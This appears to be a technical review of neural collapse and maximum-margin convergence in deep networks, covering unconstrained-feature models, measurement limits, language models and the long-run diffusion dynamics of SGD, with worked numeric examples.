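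Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, showed that for a broad class of homogeneous networks with two output classes, the path traced by θ/‖θ‖ under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) has finite length. The direction of the weights therefore converges, and so does the normalised margin of every training example. The proof needs a technical condition that excludes endless oscillation. Standard layers meet this condition, but the Mexican-hat function on which the direction circles forever does not.

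The homogeneity assumption excludes networks with additive constants or skip connections, which rules out most ResNets and DenseNets. But when Ji and Telgarsky trained a standard DenseNet on CIFAR, its normalised margins also appeared to converge. Their theorem gives no useful bound on convergence time, though, and the linear example suggests that convergence could take far longer than any real training run.

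### Features as free variables

*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) studies how the features are arranged, which the direction of the weights alone does not determine. Its unconstrained features model leaves out the rest of the network and treats the feature vector of each training image as a free variable. The optimiser adjusts these vectors and the readout W together. This simplification assumes that a large enough network could place its training images almost anywhere in feature space.

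Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, proved that collapse gives the largest margin in this model. Let there be C classes with n images each, let H be the matrix of all the features, and let q be the smallest margin. Then

q ≤ (‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(C − 1)√n),

and the two sides are equal only if the features and readout have collapsed and ‖W‖ = ‖H‖.

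The bound can be derived in a few steps. An image in class c with features h satisfies (w_c − w_j)·h ≥ q for each of the C − 1 other classes j. Adding these inequalities and averaging over all images gives

(C − 1)q ≤ Σ_c (w_c − w̄)·μ_c,

where w̄ is the average row of W and μ_c is the class mean. The right-hand side is at most ‖W‖ times the combined length of the class means. That combined length is at most ‖H‖/√n, because averaging vectors cannot increase their mean squared length. Finally, the product ‖W‖‖H‖ is at most half the sum of the squares.

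Each step is exact only if one part of collapse holds. The averaging step is exact only if all images in a class have the same features (NC1). The bound on the product is exact only if the rows of W are proportional to the class means (NC3). The sum over the other classes is exact only if all margins are equal, which, together with NC3, implies equal lengths and equal angles (NC2).

In the three-class example from the previous section, the class means have length 1 and are at 120 degrees to each other, and the readout rows equal the means. The total squared length is 6 and every margin is 1.5, which is the bound. If the means and rows are instead at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, the total squared length is still 6 but the smallest margin is only 1.

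### What weight decay changes

Without weight decay, cross-entropy has no finite minimum in this model either, and W and H grow forever. A penalty on their squared lengths creates one. Suppose a collapsed model has one image per class, and the loss for each class includes a penalty of (λ/2)(‖w_c‖² + ‖h_c‖²). Setting the derivative to zero shows that growth stops when the total probability on the wrong classes is

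λ(C − 1)/C.

For ten classes and λ = 0.001, this probability is 0.0009 and the margin is about 9.2. Reducing λ to 0.0001 raises the margin only to 11.5. The final loss is small but positive, and the features and weights can stop changing.

Ji and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Zhu and colleagues, who proved that collapse is the global minimum of the penalised model and that every other stationary point is a strict saddle. A strict saddle is a point from which the objective falls in at least one direction, so gradient methods normally move away from it. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) extended this kind of analysis to the squared loss.

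A penalty on the features differs from weight decay in a real network, which penalises the weights that produce the features. Ji and colleagues therefore studied the model without any penalty. They argued that gradient descent and cross-entropy are enough to explain collapse.

### The route under squared loss

The squared loss is easier to analyse because the best readout for fixed features has the explicit formula given in the previous section. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, used that formula to split the loss into three parts:

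- The first part measures how far the readout is from the best one for the current features.
- The second measures how far that best readout is from giving each class mean its target output. Reducing it spreads the class means into the symmetric arrangement.
- The third measures the error from scatter within classes.

In these experiments, the readout stayed close to optimal, and the error from the class means fell fastest. Most of the remaining loss came from scatter within classes. The networks therefore seem to have spaced out their classes first and then spent much of the terminal phase tightening them.

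Han and colleagues use the term "central path" for the set of states in which the readout is the best one for the current features. To solve for the motion along this path, they treated the features as free variables, left out weight decay, and continually rescaled the features to keep the scatter within classes at a standard size. This rescaling doesn't change the outputs as long as the readout is the best one. Collapse then appears as growth in the distances between class means.

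Let ω be the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them, along one direction of the class means. The loss in that direction is proportional to 1/(1 + ω²), and gradient flow gives, in suitable units of time,

ln ω + ω² + ω⁴/4 = t + constant.

For large t, ω grows as the fourth root of time, so doubling it takes sixteen times as long. The equation also explains equal spacing. If two directions start with ω = 1 and ω = 2, their constants differ by 7.4 throughout training. When the left-hand side reaches 10,000, both values are about 14.07 and differ by about 0.02%.

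The continual rescaling changes the path and speed of the motion, so these rates may not apply to ordinary training. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) removed the rescaling and proved that a measure of within-class spread strictly decreases along the central path until it reaches zero. Its analysis still treats the features as free variables.

### The route under cross-entropy

With cross-entropy and no penalty, Ji and colleagues proved that once the loss is low enough, the model can only approach directions that satisfy the KKT conditions for the largest margin. Collapse is the best of these directions, but there are others. In their example with four classes, the features of two classes point in opposite directions along one line, and those of the other two do the same along a perpendicular line. Each class's readout row equals its feature. The model classifies every example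 correctly, and gradient flow lengthens the weights and features forever without changing their directions.

This arrangement has a margin of 2 for a total squared length of 16, whereas collapse would give a margin of 2.67 for the same total. Ji and colleagues proved that the arrangement is unstable, because a small sideways change lowers the loss without increasing the total length. The same is true of every other uncollapsed arrangement. They concluded that gradient descent would avoid these arrangements and end in collapse.

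Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) point out in *Diagonalizing the Softmax* that this does not prove that training reaches collapse, because the minimum is infinitely far away and the weights could stay near an unstable arrangement for an extremely long time. They gave the first proof that gradient flow on cross-entropy converges to collapse in this model, but only for special starting points and when the number of classes is a power of two.

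From these starting points, the matrix of scores is a sum of fixed patterns, and training changes only the strength of each pattern. With four classes there are three patterns. Collapse corresponds to equal strengths, and the arrangement on two perpendicular lines corresponds to a third strength of zero. The third strength stays at zero if it starts there, but if it starts above zero, the ratios between the three strengths eventually approach 1.

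The features can take a very long time to reach their final arrangement. Suppose the strengths start at 1, 1 and 0.001. While the third is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the square of the other two, so they must reach about 100 before the third is even a tenth of their size. But those two grow only logarithmically with time, so by Garrod and colleagues' equations, this would take more than 10⁸⁰ units of time. The loss would be practically zero throughout, and the features would appear to have settled into the wrong arrangement.

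With eight or more classes, a common measure of distance from collapse can rise for long periods before it falls. Garrod and colleagues also explain why ordinary experiments rarely show this rise. When the weights start small and random and the feature space has many dimensions, the earliest phase of training already moves the scores close to the symmetric arrangement.

Ji and colleagues tested their theory by training a ResNet18 without weight decay on MNIST and CIFAR-10. All their measures of distance from collapse fell during training. But Zhao and colleagues' run of 2,000 epochs without weight decay, described in the previous section, ended up much further from collapse than a run of 200 epochs with it. Weight decay therefore seems to matter a great deal in practice, even though gradient descent alone may be enough to produce collapse in the limit.

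### The objection that free features ignore the data

The unconstrained features model contains no images and no layers below the readout, so its optimum is the same for handwritten digits as for a thousand kinds of photograph, and the same for correct labels as for random ones. In a real network, changing one weight moves the features of many images at once, and similar images are hard to separate. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, call this omission the model's major drawback. The model also cannot predict anything about held-out images, because it has no function to turn a new image into features.

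Jacot and colleagues answered the objection by proving that scatter within classes vanishes in a complete network trained by gradient descent, provided the network ends in at least two linear layers. If the network fits the data closely, all images in a class have nearly the same output, so their features can differ only in directions that the last matrix, W_L, maps to zero.

Weight decay removes the scatter in those directions too. In consecutive linear layers, the gradient of the loss leaves the difference

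W_Lᵀ W_L − W_{L−1} W_{L−1}ᵀ

unchanged under gradient flow, while weight decay shrinks it exponentially. With λ = 0.001, it halves about every 350 units of time. Once the difference is close to zero, W_{L−1} produces features only in directions that W_L uses. Scatter then has nowhere to remain, and NC1 follows.

Equal spacing and alignment with the readout need more assumptions. Jacot and colleagues proved both for solutions that are nearly optimal, or that fit the data closely and remain stable at large learning rates. The guarantee improves with the number of linear layers at the end of the network. If the strongest direction through those layers is 100 times as strong as the weakest, the corresponding ratio in the last matrix is about 10 with two layers and about 1.6 with ten. Standard image classifiers usually have one linear layer at the end.

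The proof for gradient descent also requires the first layer to have at least as many units as training images, which would be 60,000 for the full MNIST training set. It assumes the squared loss, smooth activation functions and specially scaled initial weights. So it shows that collapse can arise in a real network without free features, but it does not cover the networks in which Papyan and colleagues found collapse.

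Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, took the data into account in a three-layer network. They proved that wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, the scatter within classes is also small. For data with well-separated classes, they showed that this collapse and a vanishing test loss occur together. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* instead assumes that a training step on one image affects images in the same class more than images in other classes. This is plausible, but it assumes some of the class structure from the start.

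### Depth and low-rank solutions

Collapse is not always the best solution when a model has several layers. According to Jacot and colleagues, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) were the first to show this, for a version of the unconstrained features model with several nonlinear layers. This happens because weight decay across many layers favours low-rank matrices, which use few independent directions, whereas collapse with C classes needs C − 1 of them.

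A linear model trained with cross-entropy shows the trade-off. Suppose the scores are the product of L matrices, one of which contains the features, and weight decay applies to all of them. If the score matrix has singular values sᵢ (its strengths along independent directions), the smallest possible total squared length of the L matrices is

L · Σ sᵢ^(2/L).

For ten classes and a margin of 1, collapse needs nine directions of strength 1, which gives a penalty of 9L for L matrices. Spacing the classes evenly around a circle needs only two directions, but each must have a strength of 26.2 because neighbouring classes are close together. Collapse has the lower penalty with two matrices (18, against 105 for the circle), but the circle has the lower penalty with five (37, against 45 for collapse).

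This does not contradict Jacot and colleagues' theorem, which assumes the squared loss. With that loss, the targets for C classes span C independent directions, so a network that fits them cannot make its weights smaller by using fewer directions. Súkeník and colleagues (2025) also proved that in very deep ResNets and transformers with weight decay, the best solution is close to neural collapse. Skip connections may explain the difference, since they carry features through a layer without needing weights to preserve them. Neither optimality result shows that training finds the best solution.

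### A feature length at which collapse appears

Rupa examined how design choices affect the timing of collapse in runs that switched from cross-entropy to squared loss at epoch 200. On MNIST, a network with five hidden layers collapsed at about epoch 380 with a weight decay of 0.00001 and at about epoch 290 with 0.00005, but never met the criterion for collapse with 0.0005. Networks with ReLU activations reached a ratio of within-class to between-class scatter below 0.01, while those with SiLU, a smooth alternative, levelled off near 0.05.

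For each combination of network and dataset, collapse occurred at nearly the same average feature length. For the five-layer network on MNIST, this length was about 1.05 over a range of widths and weight decays. Rupa tested whether reaching this length triggers collapse by rescaling the last hidden layer at the time of the switch, which gave the features an average length of 4.9, 16.2 or 48.7. All nine runs, three per starting length, collapsed. The average length at collapse was between 1.05 and 1.10 for each starting length, and the average collapse times differed by only about 30 epochs. Training therefore returns the features to this length, but starting closer to it did not make collapse happen sooner.

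The unconstrained features model partly explains the number. For the squared loss with equal penalties on features and readout, Rupa derives a feature length of

√((C − 1)/C · (1 − λ/2)),

which is about 0.95 for ten classes and hardly depends on λ. That is close to the measured 1.05. A ResNet-20 on the same images, however, collapsed at a length of 5.87. The squared loss fixes only the product of the feature and readout lengths, so the network can have long features if its readout is small. How the two share that product depends on the architecture, which the model leaves out.

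### When rounding stops the motion

The theorems about endless growth assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. With two classes and a margin m, the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Once m passes about 16.6, this probability rounds to 1, so the computed loss and the gradient for the correct class's score are both exactly zero. The wrong class's score still has a gradient, but it is below 0.00000006 and shrinks as m grows.

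Rounding also affects the weights. In the one-weight example, 32-bit numbers near 14 are about a millionth apart, so a step smaller than half that gap leaves w unchanged. With a learning rate of 1, w stops at about 14.6 after roughly two million steps, although the exact solution grows forever. The margin at which the probability rounds to 1 depends on the number format. It is about 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, and about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. Even the 64-bit format cannot represent the loss of 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ in Lyu and Li's experiment, so they must have tracked it in another form, such as its logarithm.

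The motion can therefore stop before the direction has converged. In the two-example case above, with 32-bit weights and a learning rate of 1, w₁ stops at about 14.6 and w₂ at about 8.0, which leaves the weight vector about two degrees from the maximum-margin direction. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that rounding the correct class's probability to 1, which they call softmax collapse, can stop learning in networks trained without weight decay before their held-out accuracy improves. Weight decay can prevent this by keeping the margins small. In the penalised model described earlier, ten classes and λ = 0.0005 give a final margin of about 9.9, well below the 32-bit limit.

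## What neural collapse measurements leave out

NC1 describes the features of one layer, on one set of images, at one moment in training. When it is close to zero, images in that set with the same label have almost the same features. New images with that label may still have different features, the small differences that remain within a class may carry information, and the network may still be changing.

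### Training images and new images

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguished collapse on the training data from collapse on new data, or test collapse. In the weak form of test collapse, long enough training sends every new image to one of k points in feature space, where k is the number of classes. In the strong form, every new image reaches the point for its most probable class.

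Weak and strong test collapse must both hold for training sets of any size. This makes strong test collapse practically impossible, because a network trained on ten images would need features that determine the best possible answer for every new image. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, but an ordinary network would have to map a continuous range of images to k separate points.

Hui and colleagues trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks on five of the datasets from the 2020 study until the training loss was almost zero. Like Rupa, they measured the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter. This ratio usually fell close to zero on the training images, though VGG networks kept a noticeable spread on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. It never became negligible on the test images.

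The disagreement over test collapse is partly about definitions. Galanti, György and Hutter reported that collapse extends to test images and even to new classes. Hui and colleagues do not count this as test collapse, because their definition requires the spread to vanish as training continues on a fixed number of images.

More training data brings the spread on training images closer to the spread over all possible images. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) proved a bound on the gap between them. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training images per class, so four times as much data halves the bound. Wu and Mondelli's bound on the test error for well-separated classes shrinks at roughly the same rate.

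When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread of features fell on test images but rose on training images. The networks with the most collapsed training features were therefore those trained on the least data, and they did worst on new images. This comparison depends on when training stops, since all the networks might collapse completely on their training sets given unlimited time.

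Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse improves accuracy and robustness, because most of their networks improved on both while collapsing. Hui and colleagues' results are compatible with those improvements, but they show that a network with a lower NC1 isn't necessarily better. Collapse isn't necessary for good accuracy either. Hui and colleagues cite networks trained for less than one epoch, which never fit their training data but can match the test accuracy of networks that do.

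In ordinary fine-tuning, even the training features may not collapse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 on two image datasets and the language model BERT-Base on two text datasets. NC1 fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps. The training and held-out values differed by less than a factor of ten. However, the ResNet features had 100,352 dimensions, which matches the network's output before it averages over image positions. NC1 might be lower for the averaged features that the readout normally receives.

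### Transfer to finer labels

Complete collapse would remove all information about an image except its training label. Suppose ten kinds of image are split evenly between two labels. If the features collapse to one point per label, no readout of those features can get more than 20% of the ten kinds right.

Hui and colleagues tested a milder version of this. They trained one network to separate odd digits from even ones and another to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal. They saved each network at several stages and retrained all its weights to recognise the individual digits, vehicles or animals. The more collapsed a network was when saved, the lower its accuracy after retraining.

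The more collapsed networks had also trained for longer on the two-label task, so something else that changes with training time, such as the size of the weights, might explain the result. The digit experiment used only 100 test images, so each image accounts for one percentage point.

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared layers within a single network. They trained a VGG17 on 100 ImageNet classes. A penalty kept the features in its main body spread out, while fixed layers near the end encouraged collapse. They then fitted new classifiers to the frozen features for eight other datasets.

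| Part of the network | NC1 | Error on the eight other datasets | Unfamiliar images accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| Layers near the end | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |

The last column applies when the network accepts 95% of images from its original classes. The more collapsed features were worse for learning new classes but better for recognising images from outside the original ones. The two parts also differ in depth and design, so collapse may not account for the whole difference.

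### Structure inside collapsed classes

The 20% limit assumes that the features within a class are exactly equal. In a real network they are only close together, and Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) showed in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* how much information the remaining differences can contain. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on only the five pair labels. NC1 and NC2, computed for the five pairs, fell as neural collapse predicts.

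To recover the original ten classes, Yang and colleagues took the features of all the training images in each pair of classes and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points close together. A clustering algorithm then split each pair's points into two groups without using the original labels. The resulting ten groups served as new labels for the training images. Yang and colleagues then fitted a new linear readout to the frozen features, which is called a refit. To score it on the original test set, they tried every way of matching the groups to class names and kept the best one.

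The refit classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as the same network trained on all ten labels from the start. With two groups in each of five pairs, there are only 32 possible matchings, far too few to reach 93% by luck.

This result can occur even when NC1 is small, because NC1 measures the size of the differences within a class, whereas a refit depends on their pattern. For example, a network might have one feature and two labels, with class means at 1 and −1. The first label covers dogs, which average 1.01, and aeroplanes, which average 0.99, each with a standard deviation of 0.002. The second label has the same structure around −1. NC1 is about 0.00005, but a boundary at 1 still separates dogs from aeroplanes, because each group's mean is five standard deviations from it. If training shrinks all these within-class differences tenfold, NC1 falls a hundredfold,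 but the boundary separates the two groups as well as before.

The structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs. Yang and colleagues also found that the original classes formed clusters early on, and that training on the merged labels later moved those clusters closer together. When they instead split each class at random into two labels, the features first formed ten clusters and then moved towards twenty.

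How much structure survives depends on the labels and the network. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100's 20 official groups of similar classes mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, although it kept buses apart from bicycles. When classes were grouped at random, those within a group stayed much better separated. This may partly explain why transfer suffered in Hui and colleagues' experiments, which merged related classes. VGG networks trained on the five CIFAR-10 pairs did not show the structure.

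### Correlations between units

In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) examined how the individual units of a layer vary together. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on four image datasets for 300 epochs, using the squared loss and ten random starts per dataset.

For each class, the method calculates the correlation between every pair of units across the training images and ignores its sign. It treats these correlations as links and keeps the strongest set that joins all the units without forming a loop. It then sorts the 4,095 remaining correlations by size and measures the difference between two such lists as the average squared gap between entries at the same position. Sorting discards which units each link joins, so the method compares only the links' overall strength.

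To measure variability within a class, they randomly split its images in half and compared the lists from each half. If the correlations were a stable property of the class, the two lists would be nearly the same. The table gives averages for the last hidden layer. A unit is silent for a class if it outputs zero for every training image in that class.

| Dataset | NC1, before training → end | Difference between halves (× 10⁻⁴), before training → end | Silent units per class, before training → partway → end |
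|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.7 → 59 | 19% → 14% → 26% |
| FashionMNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.7 → 169 | 21% → 10% → 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 1.0 → 59 | 14% → 3% → 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 4.7 → 68 | 20% → 6% → 56% |

NC1 fell at least 300-fold, while the difference between halves rose between 14-fold and 242-fold, mostly in the terminal phase. These results are compatible because scale does not affect correlations. Shrinking every deviation from the class mean by a factor of 100 would reduce NC1 by a factor of 10,000 without changing any correlations. Since the difference between halves rose, the pattern of the remaining variation must also have changed.

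Many units also became silent for some classes but not others. On CIFAR-100, all but one of the 4,096 units did. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto suggest that collapse itself could silence units in these networks, which use ReLU. If the class means overlap little, each unit is active for a few classes and outputs zero for the rest.

Silent units distort the comparison between classes. Their correlations are undefined, so the researchers set them to zero. As a result, two classes with different numbers of silent units look different regardless of how the other units behave. To correct for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only units that were silent for fewer than 20% of the classes. The difference between halves still rose 63-fold on MNIST, 217-fold on FashionMNIST and 47-fold on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, only 161 units remained and the evidence was much weaker.

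The increase in distance between classes was less robust to the correction. Before the correction, the distance ended above its starting value on all four datasets. After the correction, it ended only slightly above that value on MNIST and slightly below it on CIFAR-10.

Nearly silent units may explain part of what remains. If two units respond only to the same one image out of 5,000, their correlation is 1 in the half that contains the image and undefined in the other half. The correction does not remove such units. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto used only one random split per run and tested only ReLU networks with the squared loss. Their evidence is correlational, so the changes may come from longer training rather than from collapse.

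### Collapse and later learning

A network that has trained for a long time on one task sometimes learns the next one worse than a fresh network would, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Collapse could plausibly contribute to it by removing differences between examples of the same class that would be useful for the next task.

In *Can We Understand Plasticity Through Neural Collapse?* (2023), Bonifazi, Chalas and colleagues trained a small network on 140 versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Training accuracy declined from task to task while NC1 rose, so the network collapsed less as it lost plasticity, probably because a network can't collapse on data it can't fit.

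When training on the first task was extended from 1 to 100 epochs, NC1 soon levelled out, but performance on later tasks kept getting worse. In a second experiment, a ResNet was trained on half of CIFAR-10 and then on the full dataset. More collapse was associated with lower final accuracy during roughly the first 100 epochs of the initial stage, but not after that. Training time could therefore be causing both collapse and the loss of plasticity.

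Bonifazi and colleagues also tried to reduce collapse directly by adding an NC1 term to the loss, and final accuracy improved. But the loss they give is the cross-entropy plus 0.05 times NC1, and minimising it would encourage collapse. Unless the plus sign is a misprint, the experiment supports the opposite of their conclusion. They also acknowledge that other penalties, such as weight decay, might help as much.

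Other researchers explain the loss of plasticity without neural collapse. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) links it to units that stop responding or duplicate one another. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) found that the loss surface becomes flat in most directions at the start of a new task, so gradient descent has little slope to follow.

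Forgetting old tasks is a separate problem. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, trained networks on a sequence of tasks while replaying some stored examples from earlier ones. Even a small store kept the old classes separable, so a refitted readout could still identify them, but the network's own readout needed a much larger store. Collapse makes this worse because when the features of a class's few stored images shrink to nearly a single point, many boundaries classify those images perfectly, and most of those boundaries misclassify other images of the same class.

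NC1 computed on the current task does not measure changes in the features of old classes. Without replay, those features can keep changing after the network has collapsed on the current task. Lanzillotta and colleagues show that weight decay then multiplies the old class means by 1 − ηλ at every step, the same factor by which it shrinks the weights. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a weight decay λ of 0.0005, the means halve about every 139,000 steps.

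### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, so each token in its vocabulary is a class. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. The symmetric arrangement would need 29,232 feature dimensions, but the models had at most 1,024. Some tokens were also far more common than others.

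Zero training error is also impossible, because the same text can continue in different ways. More than half of the stories begin "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of those. Even a perfect model would have an average loss of at least 0.56 at that point.

The models moved part of the way towards collapse. Wider models and longer training reduced the spread within each token's features and distributed the token means more evenly, but did not align the readout better with the means. Wu and Papyan also trained 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of the training data. The spread within tokens explained 19% of the variation in held-out loss (p = 0.0485), which is weak evidence because they tested seven measures. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule explained 49% (p = 0.0001).

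*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measured 14 pretrained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, between 79% and 91% of the variance in the features was among contexts followed by the same token. In the other, GPT-2 XL, the share was 69%. The share did not consistently fall as models got larger.

Abrahao argues that this variance stores information about the context. For a category of two tokens, such as "he" and "she", he proved that the features must have a spread of at least

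D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R².

D is the average squared distance of the features from their mean, q is the average probability of "he", and I is the information that the context gives about the choice between "he" and "she". R is the largest allowed length of the difference between the two tokens' readout rows. If half the contexts make "he" 90% likely and the other half make "she" 90% likely, then q is 0.5 and I is 0.37. With R = 1, D must then be at least 1.47.

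This bound rules out collapse of the whole category to one point. It would still allow each token to collapse to its own point, but uncertainty about the next word rules that out. In the example, one in ten of the contexts that precede "he" favours "she". If the features take just two values, one for each kind of context, 36% of their variance lies within tokens. If the context always determined the word, that share could be zero.

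The structure of language models also changes in both directions during training. Abrahao divided the tokens into ten categories and tracked the share of variance that lay between categories in versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, saved during training. The share peaked at 15–21% within the first 512 steps and then fell to about 6%. In four of the six models, it later rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 while the loss continued to improve. A single measurement partway through training would have missed this later rise.

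### What a small NC1 supports

A small NC1 indicates that, in the measured layer, training examples with the same label differ little compared with the distances between classes. NC1 alone doesn't support claims about new images, which require held-out data, or about lost information, which require a test such as a refit.

A network can keep changing while NC1 stays small and constant, even if the other three measures are constant too. In the earlier example of three class means 120 degrees apart, rotating the features and the readout together by 90 degrees leaves all four measures and every score the same, but it moves each class mean by 1.4 times its own length. Detecting this movement requires comparing the features of the same images at two points in training.

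## Trained ImageNet networks that keep moving when training resumes

In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training five image classifiers already trained on ImageNet (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and three VGG networks) and measured how far the weights moved. Each network trained for ten more epochs, or about 50,000 steps, with the settings from the end of its original training: batches of 256 images, a momentum of 0.9, and a learning rate of 0.0001 for the ResNets and 0.00001 for the VGGs.

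Every 250 steps they recorded the squared length of the latest step and the squared distance from the starting weights. The squared step stayed nearly constant in all five networks. The squared distance kept growing, roughly as a power of the number of steps k:

squared distance ∝ k^c.

The paper describes the networks' performance as converged but gives no tolerance, so the loss may still have been falling slightly.

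The exponent c is 1 in ordinary diffusion, or Brownian motion, where each step is independent of the ones before it. If later steps tend to undo earlier ones, c is below 1 and the movement is called sub-diffusion. If steps tend to continue in the same direction, c is above 1 and the movement is called super-diffusion, up to c = 2 for a straight line at constant speed. Both are called anomalous diffusion. When the number of steps grows a hundredfold, the distance itself grows about threefold for c = 0.5, tenfold for c = 1 and a hundredfold for c = 2.

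### One weight with constant noise

The noisy weight x from the first section, with loss dx²/2, shows why the step length and the distance have to be measured separately. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step is

x ← (1 − 0.1d)x + 0.1ξ,

where d is the curvature of the loss and ξ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

At curvature 1, the variance of x settles at about 0.053. From then on, the average squared displacement over k steps is 0.105(1 − 0.9^k). Its ceiling of 0.105 is twice the variance because the starting and ending positions both vary. If x started exactly at the minimum, the ceiling would be 0.053. At curvature 0, nothing pulls the weight back, and the average squared displacement grows by 0.01 a step.

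| Steps | Squared displacement, curvature 1 | Squared displacement, curvature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.105 | 10 |

The average squared step is 0.0105 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so step size alone barely distinguishes a weight trapped near a minimum from one that is wandering away.

The distance a network moves can also keep growing when its weights already follow a stationary distribution, so a growing distance does not prove that the network is wandering away. Movement along a direction with curvature d takes about 1/(ηd) steps to level off. At a learning rate η of 0.1, a direction with curvature 0.001 takes about 10,000 steps. A network has millions of directions with very different curvatures, so its total distance can keep growing long after the steepest directions have levelled off.

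### A particle with friction

Kunin and colleagues explained the movement with a model from physics. SGD with momentum stores a velocity v alongside the weights θ and updates both at each step:

v ← βv − g − λθ

θ ← θ + ηv

Here g is the gradient on the current batch, β is the momentum and λ is the weight decay. Kunin and colleagues approximated these updates as the motion of a particle through a landscape whose height is the loss plus the weight decay penalty. The particle has mass η(1 + β)/2 and friction 1 − β, and gradient noise pushes it in random directions. At the ResNets' settings, the mass is 0.000095 and the friction is 0.1.

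To solve the model, they assumed that the loss forms a quadratic basin around the trained weights. The basin's shape is described by the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue ρ is the curvature in one of those directions. They also assumed that the variance of the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature, and equals σ²ρ/S for a batch of S images.

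Under these assumptions, steep directions pull the weights back harder but also kick them harder, and the two effects cancel. If weight decay is negligible, the variance of the weights is the same in every direction with positive curvature:

ησ² / (2S(1 − β)).

The weights therefore scatter as if they were in a round bowl, however stretched the real basin is. Kunin and colleagues call this effective landscape the modified loss. But the variance of the weights' velocities is proportional to the curvature, so the weights move faster along steep directions.

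They tested these predictions on a ResNet-18 during five more epochs of training. They followed its path along the directions with the highest and thirtieth-highest curvature, which differed about sixfold. The path covered both directions about equally, although the loss rose much faster along the first. The velocities were uneven in the way the model predicted.

The model also predicts oscillation. A swinging pendulum traces a loop on a plot of its velocity against its position, and noise makes the loop irregular without stopping it. The ResNet-18's path looked like a noisy clockwise rotation when plotted this way along each of the two directions, at a different frequency in each.

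### What the step length shows

The formula for the average squared step is

η²σ² tr(H) / (S(1 − β²)),

where tr(H) is the sum of all the curvatures. Doubling the learning rate should quadruple the squared step, and doubling the batch size should halve it. Raising the momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 should make it about 9.5 times as large.

Kunin and colleagues resumed training the ResNet-18 for two epochs at a time, with 20 learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, 20 batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 and 20 momentum values from 0.8 to 0.99. Calculating tr(H) for a large network takes too much computation, so they estimated σ² tr(H) from the steps in a single run and used that estimate to predict the steps in the others. The predictions matched the measured steps almost exactly.

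The match is weak evidence about the shape of the loss, although Kunin and colleagues took it as strong evidence that the network stayed in the same quadratic basin. The formula also follows from a simpler argument that involves no basin. The velocity is a sum of past gradients with weights 1, β, β² and so on. If independent noise dominates those gradients, their variances add with weights 1, β², β⁴ and so on, which sum to 1/(1 − β²). The match is therefore good evidence that the size of the noise barely changed between settings.

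### Why a larger learning rate lowers the exponent

The squared distance after many steps is the sum of all the squared steps plus the products of every pair of different steps. If the products are positive on average, the distance grows faster than in ordinary diffusion. If they are negative, it grows more slowly. In the particle model, the sign depends on the damping ratio in each direction:

ζ = (1 − β) / √(2η(1 + β)(ρ + λ)).

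When the damping ratio is below 1, the particle overshoots and swings back, so later steps undo earlier ones. At the ResNet settings, this happens in directions with a curvature above about 26. A tenfold increase in the learning rate lowers that threshold to about 2.6, so many more directions may oscillate. In the experiments, raising the learning rate lowered the diffusion exponent c. Kunin and colleagues concluded that a larger learning rate slows long-range movement.

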